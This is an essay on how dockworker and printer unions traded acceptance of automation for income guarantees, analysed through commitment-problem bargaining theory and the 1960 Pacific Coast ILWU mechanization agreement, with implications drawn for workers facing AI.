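# Bargaining for guarantees before automation removes workers' leverage: the record of dockworkers and printers, and its use for AI

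## What happens to workers' bargaining power when machines can do their work?

Workers' bargaining power comes partly from their ability to stop work. A machine that can do the same work weakens that power, but seldom at once. For some years the employer may still need the workers to let the machine in, to run it, or at least not to strike against it. In the second half of the twentieth century, unions of dockworkers and newspaper printers used such periods to trade their resistance to new equipment for guarantees of income or employment for people already in the trade. Employers then had to honor those guarantees for decades, even as they needed the workers less each year.

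Artificial intelligence has brought the question back. In *Losing Leverage*, a 2023 essay on US labor law, Estlund notes that machines are acquiring cognitive and sensory abilities long thought uniquely human, which puts a growing range of jobs at risk. Some unions have already negotiated contract terms on AI.

### Leverage and replaceability

Leverage is the loss one side can impose on the other by refusing to cooperate. Estlund treats it as a matter of which side can replace the other more easily. If a worker leaves, the employer has to find a substitute and the worker has to find a comparable job. A contractor, a plant in a lower-wage state or a machine all make the employer's search easier.

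Estlund also suggests that an employer can gain from the option to automate without using it. If a firm could realistically automate a job, its workers are already in a weaker position to ask for more, much as high unemployment weakens people who still have work. She offers this as a hypothesis and says she lacks the tools to test it. If she is right, workers have less time to bargain than it seems, because their leverage starts to fall once the machine is a credible threat, which may be years before anyone installs it.

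New York's elevator operators lost most of their bargaining power when landlords installed elevators that passengers could run themselves. Freeman recounts in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, a chapter of his history of working-class New York, that the operators could paralyze the city by striking at the end of the Second World War. Between 1950 and 1970, their number fell from over 24,000 to about 11,000. Their union won some severance pay, pensions and retraining but could not slow the replacement.

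Leverage does not always shrink in step with the number of jobs. It seems to depend more on whether the product can still get out without the workers. *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* (Levinson, 2012) describes a strike by a few hundred office clerks at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, half a century after containers arrived. The strike affected about $1 billion of trade a day because thousands of dockworkers would not cross the clerks' picket lines. New York's printers, by contrast, lost their leverage. In the winter of 1962–63, their strike and the lockout that followed stopped most of the city's daily papers for 114 days, but in 1974, Freeman reports, managers at the *Daily News* got the paper out without them.

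US law does little to make up for lost leverage. Unless a contract provides otherwise, an employer may dismiss people without giving a reason, and since 1938 the courts have allowed employers to hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay and conditions. An employer with a unionized workforce may have to bargain before automating, but Estlund explains that this duty is less likely to apply the more capital the change requires, and often the more jobs it eliminates. Even when the duty applies, the employer may automate once talks reach a deadlock. The union keeps a right to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, but it has to negotiate any further protection into a contract.

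### What a collective agreement does

A collective agreement is a contract between a union and one or more employers, usually for a fixed number of years. Besides setting pay, it commonly requires just cause for dismissal and bases the order of layoffs on seniority. When it expires, either side can reopen any of its terms. The union can strike, and the employer can lock the workers out, refusing to let them work until they accept its terms. Notteboom's *Port Labor* traces most dock strikes to disputes over renewal. While the agreement is in force, the parties usually take disputes to a joint committee or to an arbitrator, an outsider whose ruling they have agreed to accept.

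A 1961 dispute on the New York subway had most of these elements. In the middle of contract talks, the Transit Authority scheduled a test of a crewless train on the short shuttle line under 42nd Street. The Transport Workers Union threatened an immediate systemwide strike, and the arbitrator Theodore Kheel ordered the Authority to postpone the test. On December 28, according to Freeman, the two sides signed a contract that ruled out layoffs only for its two-year term and put a motorman aboard the automated train during its trial. The motormen were then lucky that the Authority found the savings disappointing and eventually gave up the automated shuttle.

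The Authority had in any case been cutting jobs more quietly through attrition, by not replacing workers who retired, died or resigned. This reduced its workforce from 42,068 in 1955 to 34,360 in 1960. The union tacitly accepted it. No current member loses a job through attrition, and the people who would have been hired have no vote in the union.

Work rules govern how people do their work, such as the size of a crew, the weight of a load, and who may touch which machine. Carlsson writes in *Mechanization on the Waterfront* that dockworkers on the Pacific Coast struck repeatedly to keep the load in each sling under 2,100 pounds, and that crews of eight developed a custom in which four men worked while the other four played cards. Employers called this paying for idleness, while the men saw it as protection against a faster and more dangerous pace. Such rules were worth a great deal of money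 to an employer who wanted them gone, so a union could sell them.

Jurisdiction is a union's contractual right to have its members do certain work. It becomes contentious when a new technology moves that work to another place or to other people. In a 1980 case about shipping containers, the US Supreme Court set two conditions for a jurisdiction clause to be lawful. The union must be trying to preserve work its members have traditionally done, and the employer who signs must have the power to assign that work. A union that uses its contract to take over other people's work can break the law.

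Registration determines who counts as a dockworker. Ships arrive irregularly, and on many waterfronts foremen used to pick men from a crowd for each job, a practice called the shape-up. In New York it led to kickbacks because there were always more men than jobs. Ports that moved away from the shape-up drew up an official list of dockworkers. In the pools that Notteboom describes, employers must first seek casual labor through a central hall, and registered workers receive a minimum payment or unemployment benefit when there are no ships. A 1973 international convention made registers and priority in hiring a general standard, though many countries never ratified it. A register also fixes the number of people a guarantee covers, so if no names are added, the cost of the guarantee ends once the last registered worker leaves.

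### From the sling to the container

Before containers, trucks brought loose cargo to the head of the pier. Longshoremen (the American term for dockworkers) unloaded it piece by piece, checked and sorted it, stacked it on pallets, drove it by forklift to the ship's side and hoisted it by sling or hook into the hold, where other men stowed it. Mills writes in *The San Francisco Waterfront* that a gang under the Pacific Coast contract had a boss, two winch drivers, six men in the hold, six on the dock and a lift driver. As many as ten gangs of sixteen to twenty men might work one general cargo ship, Mills adds.

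This work was slow, and a ship earns no money in port. The National Research Council's *Case Studies in Maritime Innovation* (1978) put port costs at 60 percent or more of the total cost of moving goods, depending on the route. Between 1947 and 1959, longshore labor costs rose 118 percent while productivity fell.

The trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean addressed the problem by leaving the cargo in its box. In April 1956 his converted tanker *Ideal X* sailed from Port Newark to Houston with 58 truck bodies, detached from their wheels, on a raised deck. Eighteen months later, the *Gateway City* carried 226 containers, many stacked in racks below deck (Brian Cudahy, TR News, 2006). Another line, Matson, put its cranes on the shore instead of on the ship, and most ports later copied it. A crane could now lift a sealed box straight from a truck chassis to its slot on the ship. The Supreme Court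 cited one estimate that containers cut a ship's time in port from seven or eight days to 36 to 48 hours, and another that they cut it from three days to eight hours.

Container shipping at first depended on dockworkers' consent. In 1961 the Grace Line converted two ships to carry 476 containers each between the United States and the Caribbean. Longshore unions in Venezuela refused to handle the containers, and the venture failed. According to the National Research Council volume, the setback was felt throughout the industry. A shipowner who had paid for container ships and cranes stood to lose far more from a refusal than one with an old freighter.

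Containers eliminated the sorting, carrying and stowing of individual pieces on the pier and in the hold. Crane driving was the most visible new job. Much of the handwork survived as the packing and unpacking of containers, which Notteboom rates as up to five times as labor-intensive as loading or unloading a vessel, but people could do it in a warehouse miles from the water. Longshoremen had also tallied cargo, planned how to load each ship and repaired the equipment. According to Levinson, people at computers took over the tallying and planning, and the repair shops moved inland. FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* accuses employers of moving container work to get it away from militant unions. That may be so, although cheaper land and labor would have been reason enough to move it.

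In New York, about 35,000 dockworkers were on the register in 1954. By 1989, Freeman reports, about 8,000 moved 50 percent more goods than the 35,000 had, which is roughly six and a half times as much per worker. Containers explain only part of the drop in numbers, because the authorities had also removed men who worked too few hours from the register.

### From metal type to the screen

For more than four hundred years, printers set type by hand, picking each letter from a case. The Linotype, introduced in the late nineteenth century, let an operator type at a keyboard and cast a whole line of text in molten lead, called a slug. Correcting one wrong letter meant replacing the whole slug (Library of Congress, 2022). Make-up men worked beside the editors to fit the slugs into a frame the size of the page. *back when news was physical* (2015), a description of a film shot at the *New York Times*,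 compares their exchange with the editors to a construction project made of words. Other workers then made a mold of the finished page for the printing plates.

Machines replaced this process in stages. The teletypesetter ran a Linotype from punched paper tape, so someone could do the typing outside the composing room, even in another building. Photocomposition eliminated the lead. It produced columns of type as photographic images, which workers pasted onto a board to make up the page. Vault, a careers guide, dates its commercial use to the 1950s. Computers then took over control of typesetting. Grunwald (1971) quotes a count of 1,093 computerized typesetting installations worldwide in 1969.

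The *Times* used its 61 Linotypes to set an issue for the last time on the night of July 1–2, 1978. One typesetter retired that day because he did not want to learn the new process, according to the People's Graphic Design Archive's *Farewell ETAOIN SHRDLU*.

Typing at a terminal and pasting up pages replaced casting lines and making up pages in metal, but paste-up did not last either. ruk.ca's *farewell etaoin shrdlu* describes an apprenticeship in paste-up as late as 1990, yet Vault's *industry outlook* lists both paste-up workers and typesetters among those largely replaced by computer-trained workers. Customers now do much of the composition themselves. Printers who retrained in 1978 had moved into a second trade that was also disappearing.

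### The bargain, and what it means for it to survive

Dockworkers and printers gave up their resistance at the start, in return for employers' promises of later protection. Their unions surrendered work rules, a veto over equipment, or the threat to strike against it. Some employers promised an income guarantee, which is pay for a minimum number of hours whether or not there is work. Others promised a lifetime job guarantee, or money for pensions and early retirement. Freeman describes the printers' version as job guarantees for the present workforce in exchange for management's right to eliminate future jobs.

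When workers accept machines in exchange for guarantees, the employer can install the machines within a few years, and the union cannot easily get them removed. The workers receive what they were promised over twenty or thirty years, during which their leverage falls. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem because a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise now to keep today's terms.

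Holding out also has risks. In 1954 the American Safety Razor Company decided to move from Brooklyn to Virginia and offered severance, early retirement and relocation benefits if its workers kept production normal until the transfer. The union agreed verbally but kept campaigning against the move, and the company would not sign until the campaign stopped. Six hundred workers occupied the plant to get the pledges in writing. The company withdrew the benefits and left, taking eighteen production workers with it. In a union survey six months after the plant closed, 74 percent of the members who replied were still out of work. These jobs were lost to relocation rather than machines, but Freeman's account shows how little a strike can achieve against an employer who is already leaving.

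Saying that a guarantee "survived" can mean that the clause stayed in force, that the money was paid, or that the occupation continued, and one can happen without the others. A clause may remain in the contract after the last person it covers has retired. A fund may keep paying after the parties have rewritten the clause that created it, and a valid clause is worth little if the employer has closed. Whether an occupation continued depends partly on how broadly one defines it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1953) treated hand compositors and Linotype operators as separate occupations, each with its own outlook. Linotype operation ended at the *Times* in 1978, but the broader occupation of arranging text on pages still exists.

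A generation of printers and longshoremen lived out their lives in economic security while their occupations nearly disappeared, which Freeman calls "a magnificent accomplishment of trade unionism." He also concludes that New York's unions generally failed to protect jobs for the generations that followed. Both can be true because an employer can honor an attrition agreement by paying the registered dockworkers or printers it covers until they retire and hiring no one to replace them.

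## Why is a promise to keep today's terms hard to trust?

An employer may sincerely promise dockworkers an income for life, yet both sides may know that the workers will be unable to enforce the promise later. Political scientists worked out the logic of such promises mainly to explain wars, and economists did so for political reform and contracts between firms. Much of this logic also applies to unions and employers, although they, unlike warring states, have courts that can enforce a contract.

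### Wars that neither side wants

Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is costly, under broad conditions some peaceful settlement exists that both states would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because each has private knowledge of its own strength or resolve, and a reason to bluff about it. They may also fail because of the commitment problem, in which one of them is unable to bind itself to keep the bargain, even if both know everything relevant.

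In Fearon's model, state A makes a demand in every period and state B either gives in or fights. A's chance of winning a war will rise after the first period and stay higher. From then on, A will demand as much as it can without making B prefer to fight. The most A can do for B beforehand is to demand nothing in the first period. If B's coming loss of strength is large compared with the harm it would suffer from fighting, even that is too little, and B attacks while its chances are still good. B fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger A, even if it doesn't expect A to attack later or suspect A's motives. Fearon writes that Russian leaders before 1914 might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held them to it once Russia had grown stronger. He thinks this made Berlin readier to risk a war, but not that it alone caused the First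 World War.

Another of Fearon's cases is closer to automation. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press them for more. A union that lets a machine in likewise weakens its position in the next negotiation. Fearon adds that this kind of concession leads to war only if the parties cannot divide it into small steps. An employer might be able to divide it by bringing in machines one pier at a time, but not if the system works only when complete.

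Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that one mechanism lies behind these cases and several others. Two sides divide a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either can use force to secure a share, but doing so destroys part of the total. Agreement breaks down when power shifts too far and too fast, because the rising side can credibly promise only a limited amount. Let each period's total be 1, B the present value of the whole stream, M what the rising side will be able to secure alone from the next period on, and δ the weight that both sides put on the next period. The most the rising side can credibly offer today is 1 + δ(B − M), because offering more would mean promising to accept less than it could take.

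A fairly small shift can be enough. In one version of Powell's model, war follows when the rise in the rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that would survive the fighting, is greater than the fraction that would be destroyed. If a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a rise of just over 11 percentage points leads to war, provided both sides care enough about the future.

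### Votes instead of transfers

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them, when paying off the poor would have cost less. In their model, each period has a probability q of being one in which the poor can threaten revolution. The elite can tax itself to pay the poor while the threat lasts, but the payments stop once it passes. If q is low, the poor expect few payments and would rather revolt. The elite then has to extend the vote, which changes who sets taxes in every later period. If q is high, temporary payments are enough, because the poor will soon be able to demand them again.

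The evidence for this account is mixed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which reviewed the work when it awarded the economics prize, cites a study by Haggard and Kaufman, who found conflict over distribution in more than half of about sixty transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000. But Treisman classed only a third of the democratizations he examined as deliberate, though the Academy objects to how he coded them. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 Reform Act, as saying that he was reforming to prevent revolution. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misread him.

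Acemoglu and Robinson later used similar reasoning to explain why rulers sometimes block new technology. The Academy's example is the nineteenth century, when Britain and the United States industrialized quickly while Russia and Austria-Hungary lagged. On this view, the Russian and Austrian elites could see that industry would make their countries richer, but they held it back because they might lose power and nobody could credibly promise to compensate them afterwards. A union may refuse a productive machine for the same reason.

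### Hold-up

Economists call a closely related problem hold-up, and Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) gave the classic account of it in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. One party makes an investment that pays off only if another party keeps cooperating. Once the money is spent, the other party can demand better terms. An investor who foresees this invests less or goes elsewhere.

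Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, applied the idea to a union and a firm. Without binding contracts, shareholders earn less. The union is also worse off if its power is above a critical level, but better off if its power is below that level. If the firm expects the union to claim much of the return on new equipment, it buys less equipment, which leaves less to share.

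Hold-up can therefore leave the employer needing a guarantee, as it did the Grace Line once it had converted its ships and Venezuelan longshoremen refused to handle the containers. Whether the workers or the employer should worry more depends on how the machines change the damage a strike can cause.

### How two sides divide the gains

Estimating the size of these effects requires a rule for how the parties split what they produce, and the usual one is Nash bargaining. Each side has a fallback, the payoff it gets without an agreement, and the two settle on the split that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. When both sides have equal bargaining power and money can pass freely between them, each gets its fallback plus half of what agreement adds. The fallbacks reflect what each side can do to the other as well as what it would have alone, as Mohseni (2026) stresses in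 applying the theory to humans and AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*.

Suppose a port produces 100 per period with manual labor, and a strike would destroy 60 of it. Without an agreement, the employer keeps 40 and the workers get nothing, assuming they have no strike pay or other jobs. An agreement saves the 60. If the workers take w of it, the employer gains 60 − w, and the product of the two gains, w(60 − w), is largest at w = 30. So the workers get 30 and the employer gets 70.

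If the employer installs machines after the first period, output rises to 140, but a strike destroys only 10 of it. The employer would therefore keep 130 without an agreement, and an agreement saves the other 10. The two sides split that 10 equally, so the workers get 5 and the employer gets 135.

### Two periods and one machine

Suppose also that the workers can keep the machines out, that the machines cost nothing, and that money is worth the same in both periods. The totals are then as follows.

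| | Workers, period 1 + period 2 | Employer, period 1 + period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers refuse the machines | 30 + 30 = 60 | 70 + 70 = 140 | 200 |
| Workers accept on a bare promise | 30 + 5 = 35 | 70 + 135 = 205 | 240 |
| Workers accept for 45 paid up front | 75 + 5 = 80 | 25 + 135 = 160 | 240 |

The employer may promise to keep paying 30 in the second period, but by then the workers can threaten only 10 of output, and bargaining brings their pay down to 5. The workers can foresee this, so they compare total pay of 35 if they accept automation with 60 if they don't, and they refuse. Forty units of output are never produced, even though both sides understood the figures and acted in good faith.

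A payment in the first period solves the problem. Accepting the machines costs the workers 25 and gains the employer 65, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. Splitting the net gain equally means a payment of 45, which leaves each side 20 better off. The employer has to pay before the machines are in place, because after that it has no reason to.

If the employer can raise only 20, the workers would still refuse, because accepting would leave them with 30 + 20 + 5 = 55. The employer earns 70 in the first period, but most of that may have gone to lenders or shareholders. It can secure 130 alone in the second period, so by Powell's ceiling it can credibly promise the workers at most 10 of the 140. Even if it gave up all 10, the workers would have 60, the same as they get by refusing. An employer that could hand over its whole first-period income could make the deal, so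 the deal fails here because the employer has both a commitment problem and a shortage of cash.

The result depends heavily on how likely a refusal is to keep the machines out. Suppose the chance is only 50%. Refusing is then worth 47.5 to the workers, halfway between 60 and 35, so a payment of 12.5 is enough to win them over. The employer would pay at most 32.5. An employer with 20 in hand can now make the deal, for as little as 12.5. Estlund suggests that leverage starts to fall once automation becomes a credible threat. If so, late bargains would be easier to reach and worth less to the workers.

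The example can also be changed so that the employer needs a promise from the union, as in Grout's hold-up problem. If a strike could still stop the whole output of 140 after the machines were installed, the workers and the employer would each get 70 in the second period. The employer's total would be 140, the same as without machines, so it would not buy them if they cost anything.

### When a bare promise can hold

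People do keep promises that nobody paid for in advance, and the usual explanation is that a party that cheats today loses cooperation tomorrow. In this setting, that loss is too small to make the employer keep its promise. Suppose the port runs forever and the employer has promised 30 in every period. It has 110 per period if it keeps its word, and 130 if it breaks its word and the workers never return. An endless strike is the worst the workers can do, and the employer would still prefer it to paying. Repeated dealings can support a promise of at most 10 per period. Fearon makes a similar point about two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to be neighbors for a long time doesn't protect either of them, because a dead victim cannot retaliate.

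Repeated bargaining protects workers better while the machines are still being introduced. A union can accept the machines in steps, collect a payment at each step, and refuse further steps if the employer stops paying. The threat of refusal gives the employer a reason to keep paying, but it ends with the last step, so the final payments should be small or made early.

In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson also let both sides base their actions on the whole history of their dealings. Temporary payments then prevent revolution in more cases, but if threats of revolution are rare enough, the elite still has to extend the vote. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they have since corrected the paper's main proposition, so I trust the direction of the result more than its exact thresholds.

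Concern for its reputation may lead an employer to keep its promise, because other crafts at the same firm, or unions at other ports, may refuse their own deals if they see the first one fail. In the two-period example, the employer saves 25 by paying 5 instead of 30, so the threat of a damaged reputation deters it only if the damage would cost more than 25. The other workers must also have something to withhold, and must think their own case similar enough to learn from this one. If the same machines are weakening all of them, their distrust does the employer little harm. An owner who plans to sell or close the business has even less to lose.

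A promise is easier to trust where the employer still depends on the workers. Suppose a strike after automation destroys d instead of 10, so that the workers' share in the second period is d/2. Without any payment in advance, they accept the machines only if d is at least 60, so a strike must do as much damage as it did before automation. With 20 paid up front, a d of 20 is enough. The workers do fairly well in this case because they can bargain again, not because the employer keeps a promise. The dockworkers at Los Angeles and Long Beach who would not cross the clerks' picket lines still had this leverage.

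An employer might even choose to remain partly dependent on its workers. Fearon observes that a rising state can gain by giving away part of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a state that won territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. In the example, an employer with only 20 in hand gives up 5 in the second period if it leaves d at 20 instead of 10, but in return it gets its machines and its total is 180 instead of 140.

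Research on Imperial Russia supports only part of this reasoning. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2016) compares districts before and after the reforms of the 1860s, which created new local self-government bodies. Peasants received less representation where unrest had been more frequent, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts for groups that can renew their threats. But later redistribution did not fit the model's commitment mechanism. People with recurring leverage may therefore get payments instead of power, but not in the pattern the theory predicts.

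The remaining possibility is an outside enforcer. If a court could make the employer pay an extra 25 to 65 in the second period, the deal would go through with no cash in advance, even for the employer who can raise only 20. Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* traces bad policies to the lack of any outside agency that can coerce the people in power. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem*, groups reached better joint outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some players had them.

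Unions and employers have courts and arbitrators, so they are better placed than Fearon's states, but by less than it seems. Powell remarks that arbitration saves the parties a fight only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling. A labor arbitrator's ruling binds a union and an employer only as long as their agreement lasts. If the agreement runs for three years and the promise for thirty, they have to renew the promise about nine times, each time with whatever leverage they have left. A court also cannot collect from an employer with no money, or hold the parties to terms they have since agreed to change.

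### What the historical cases should show

If this reasoning is right, unions that could keep machines out should have insisted on early payment, in cash or in money that the employer could not take back. The payments should cluster around the years when the machines arrived. Where employers were short of cash, there should be refusals, slow installation, or a search for some other security. A union that gave up its veto for nothing but distant promises that nobody could enforce would count against the theory only if it was strong, since a weak union had little to bargain with.

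We would expect long-term promises to have come with a third party, such as a court, an arbitrator, a trustee or the state, and to have lasted about as long as that party had the authority and money to enforce them. This is a stricter test than asking whether a contract mentioned arbitration, since most did.

If there was a commitment problem, we would expect employers to have reopened the terms once strikes lost their force, most likely when the agreement next expired. The terms would then have moved toward what workers could still win with their remaining leverage, though workers would have kept any money already paid. A slump in trade or a failing newspaper can also force a renegotiation, so a cut made when business was good and strikes had stopped working would be better evidence of a commitment problem than one made in a bankruptcy.

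The surviving agreements are also a biased sample. Bargains that failed for lack of trust left no contract, so the deals on record are disproportionately those in which something made the promise believable. And an employer may keep a promise simply because it has become cheap. When a guarantee covers a closed list of people, it costs less every year as they retire, die or leave, so the employer has less reason to break it even as the workers lose the power to defend it. The promise is hardest to keep in the early years, when the machines are already running and most of the people on the list are still of working age.

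## What did Pacific Coast dockworkers give up and receive in 1960?

The work rules that Pacific Coast dockworkers gave up in 1960 dated from a strike they won in 1934. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), officially ran the hiring halls jointly with employers, but it controlled them in practice because the workers elected the dispatchers who assigned jobs. According to *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen* (Weir, 2012), no employer could hire longshoremen permanently. An employer who wanted to dismiss one man had to dismiss his whole gang, and the hall sent that gang to another ship the next day.

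There were also rules on cargo handling, including a 2,100-pound limit on sling loads and eight-man hold crews in which half the men rested at a time. Employers also complained of "multiple handling". According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), longshoremen had to set cargo down on the pier and move it to another pallet before loading it.

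### The decision to sell

In 1957 the union informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that registered men held in these rules (Keesling 1979, *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*). High dock costs were driving coastal cargo onto trucks and railroads, and the union's leaders feared that the government might impose worse terms. They had also seen how much labor machines could replace. When sugar began to travel in bulk instead of bags in 1942, the labor needed to unload a ship fell from 6,650 man-hours to 1,000, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*.

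According to Carlsson, the union hoped for no speed-up, no new dangers, no one forced out of the industry, better pensions, guaranteed weekly pay if machines reduced the work, and a shorter day without loss of earnings. It had to give up the last of these goals before the main bargain, when the 1958 contract cut the regular shift from nine hours to eight and a day's pay on general cargo fell from $27.62 to $23.67.

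In August 1959 the employers agreed to put $1.5 million into a fund during the first year of a new contract. In return they could introduce labor-saving devices, but could not yet change gang sizes or other working methods. They also promised to keep the fully registered workforce at its 1958 level, less attrition. The agreement left open how to distribute the money and what would follow it.

Since the early 1950s, the employers had offered to share the gains from mechanization. When talks resumed in May 1960, they instead offered a guaranteed wage in exchange for the freedom to change work methods. The union accepted the idea, but the two sides took until October to agree on what the union would give up and how much the employers would pay.

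Because the price was fixed, the union and the employers did not have to measure the productivity gains. The employers kept elaborate productivity records from 1960 to 1963, but Keesling reports that they abandoned these as statistically unacceptable, so paying the union a share of the gains could have led to a quarrel every year. But under a fixed price, the union would receive nothing extra if the gains were large.

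### What employers could now do

The ILWU and the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargained for the shipping and stevedoring companies, reached agreement on October 18, 1960. The association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) begins by allowing employers to change work methods, use labor-saving devices and direct the work through their own representatives. Employers also no longer had to hire unnecessary men. Gang members could still be idle when the work cycle left them waiting, but the memorandum ruled out the custom of four men working while four rested.

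The union won a ban on speed-up, defined as "an onerous workload on the individual worker". Higher output per man did not count as speed-up if it came from machines, better organization or the end of the old restrictions.

The agreement kept the sling-load limit, but employers could avoid it fairly easily. The limit still applied to loads that longshoremen built, provided that the conditions, the number of men and the method were the same as when the parties first agreed on it. Otherwise the employer set the load, within safe and practical limits, and adding men or a machine counted as a change of method. In answers it gave its members when the agreement was new, later put online as *Sling Load Limits* (2025), the Pacific Maritime Association told them that they could use the new freedom in all cases if they provided the manning. Weir's claim that the union did not keep even the load limit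 is wrong about the text but close to right about its effect.

Multiple handling ended, and cargo that arrived on a pallet or as a packaged unit could go straight to the ship. The union kept jurisdiction over sorting, piling and moving cargo on the dock, so only longshoremen could do this work, but it could no longer require employers to have it done. The clause did not cover packing done away from the docks, an omission that mattered a great deal once containers spread.

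The minimum gang for general cargo now had four men in the hold, plus a winch driver, a hatch tender, two men to handle the slings and, in some ports, a gang boss. If men had to move the cargo by hand, the employer added two more to unload a ship and four more to load one. Hand loading therefore still took eight men in the hold, but all eight were supposed to work. When members asked whether most ships would have no reduction in gangs, the association replied that this depended on whether operations changed. If a palletized load spilled in the hatch, *Gang Sizes and Manning* (2025), another set of the association's answers, told employers to leave the clean-up to the four men already there.

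The clause on disputes may have mattered as much as the numbers. Men had to keep working as directed while a grievance went through committees and, if necessary, to an arbitrator. They could stop work only over a genuine issue of health or safety. If the two sides could not agree on the crew size for a new method, the employer could use its own number until someone ruled otherwise. Before the agreement, a gang might have stopped work on the ship over such a dispute.

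Employers could not all make changes immediately, however. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Q&A General* (2025) required them to clear every change through the association, and kept local rules in force until a coast committee had interpreted the agreement for every port.

### The fund

In return, the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. With the $1.5 million from 1959, the total was $29 million. A trust run jointly by the union and the association held the money, but the association alone decided how to raise it from its members. The amount was fixed, unlike the royalty that Atlantic dockworkers obtained on each ton of containerized cargo. Spread over the 23.8 million hours that longshoremen worked in 1960, $5 million comes to about 21 cents an hour, or 5 percent of their hourly labor cost.

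At least $11 million of the total was for an income guarantee. It applied when the fully registered men in a port averaged fewer than 140 hours of work in four weeks, or 35 a week, because of machines or the new work practices. The trust would then pay each eligible man $2.857 for every hour of the shortfall, less certain other income. If the average fell to 120 hours, the benefit would be about $57 for the four weeks. No one could receive more than $400.

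The rest went mainly to people leaving the industry. A man with 25 years of service could collect $7,920, either as a lump sum at 65 or as $220 a month for three years if he retired at 62 or later. If work ran short, the union and the employers could jointly require men to retire at 62, who would then receive another $100 a month until 65. Disabled men received up to $7,920, and the families of men who died received up to $5,000. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the settlement also prohibited layoffs caused by automation.

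Several limits protected the employers. If the money ran short, the trust had to cut benefits in proportion, so the employers had promised a sum of money rather than a set level of benefits. The income guarantee also didn't cover work lost to a fall in trade, so someone in each port had to decide whether hours had dropped because of machines or because of a slump.

The guarantee was also fairly limited. Its share of the fund grew by $2 million a year. For 10,500 men, about the number who later shared the unspent money, that would have covered a continuing shortfall of about five hours in every 140. A total loss of work would have used up the whole $11 million in less than three months.

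The union could also lose part of the money if a local stopped work in breach of the agreement or defied a ruling. For each day this lasted, the employers could permanently deduct up to $13,650, about one day's share of the annual $5 million. The deduction was small compared with the cost of an idle port, but it reduced every member's benefits, including those of men in ports that had kept working. It also gave employers some protection against the union using stoppages to demand more after they had paid for machines.

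The agreement and both sides' obligations under it expired on July 1, 1966. The union could then legally demand its old rules back, but it would have had to win them from employers who had by then reorganized the work and bought equipment for the new methods. The employers would owe nothing more unless the union could make them agree to it.

This arrangement dealt with the commitment problem fairly well. Employers paid during the same years as the changes, while the union could still close the coast, and they could not take back what they had paid into the trust, so workers did not have to rely on a promise of payment in 1980. Its weakness was that employers committed to the fund for only five and a half years but could expect to benefit for much longer.

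### The men without full registration

The fund covered "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, known as A men. In 1959, while the two sides were negotiating, a joint committee began recruiting a second class of longshoremen, the B men. According to Weir, the B men worked full time under the union's jurisdiction and paid it dues but could not join it. They took the jobs left after the A men had chosen, generally in the hold, and could expect to be fired for the slightest offense.

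B men had no claim on the income guarantee or the retirement money. Promotion would not have helped them much, because the agreement lasted only five and a half years, while the guarantee required three years of full registration and the retirement payment required nine. Because B men chose jobs last, they would also have lost work first if machines had reduced it. Having them in reserve made the guarantee to the A men cheaper to keep. B men were not union members, so they presumably had no vote on the agreement either.

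Weir thinks the division also weakened the union on the job. Stoppages had usually begun in the hold, where the work was hardest and a refusal to work did the most damage. Now the men in the hold were mostly young and had no union protection, while the older A men worked on the deck and the dock. He suggests that this protected the employers from trouble just as longshoremen were finding out what the work was like without the old rules. The effect he describes is plausible, though it is harder to establish whether anyone planned it.

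### What the employers saved

Keesling reprints the association's figures for hours, labor costs and tonnage, and uses them to calculate the savings. For each year, he works out how many extra hours the cargo would have needed at the 1960 rate of work, then multiplies those hours by that year's hourly labor cost. The method gives the following results for the first five years of the agreement.

| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour | Labor cost per hour | Hours saved (millions) | Value of hours saved ($ millions) |
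|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 0.837 | $4.13 | – | – |
| 1961 | 22.3 | 0.842 | $4.42 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1962 | 21.2 | 0.932 | $4.65 | 2.4 | 11.2 |
| 1963 | 22.5 | 0.964 | $4.89 | 3.4 | 16.7 |
| 1964 | 22.5 | 1.041 | $5.08 | 5.5 | 27.9 |
| 1965 | 24.4 | 1.095 | $5.31 | 7.5 | 39.9 |

Over five years, output per hour rose by 31 percent, and the hours saved were worth about $96 million. Employers paid $25 million into the fund in that time, roughly a quarter of what the saved hours were worth. Carlsson puts the savings much higher, at about $200 million for the whole period to 1966, but he doesn't say where that figure comes from.

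The $96 million could be too high or too low. Some of the gain would have come without the agreement, as shippers turned to bulk cargo and larger units. The tonnage figures are also crude, since they count a ton of dry bulk as a fifth of a ton of general cargo and make no other adjustment for changes in the mix of cargo. But the method counts only labor, so the table omits the money shipowners saved when ships left port sooner.

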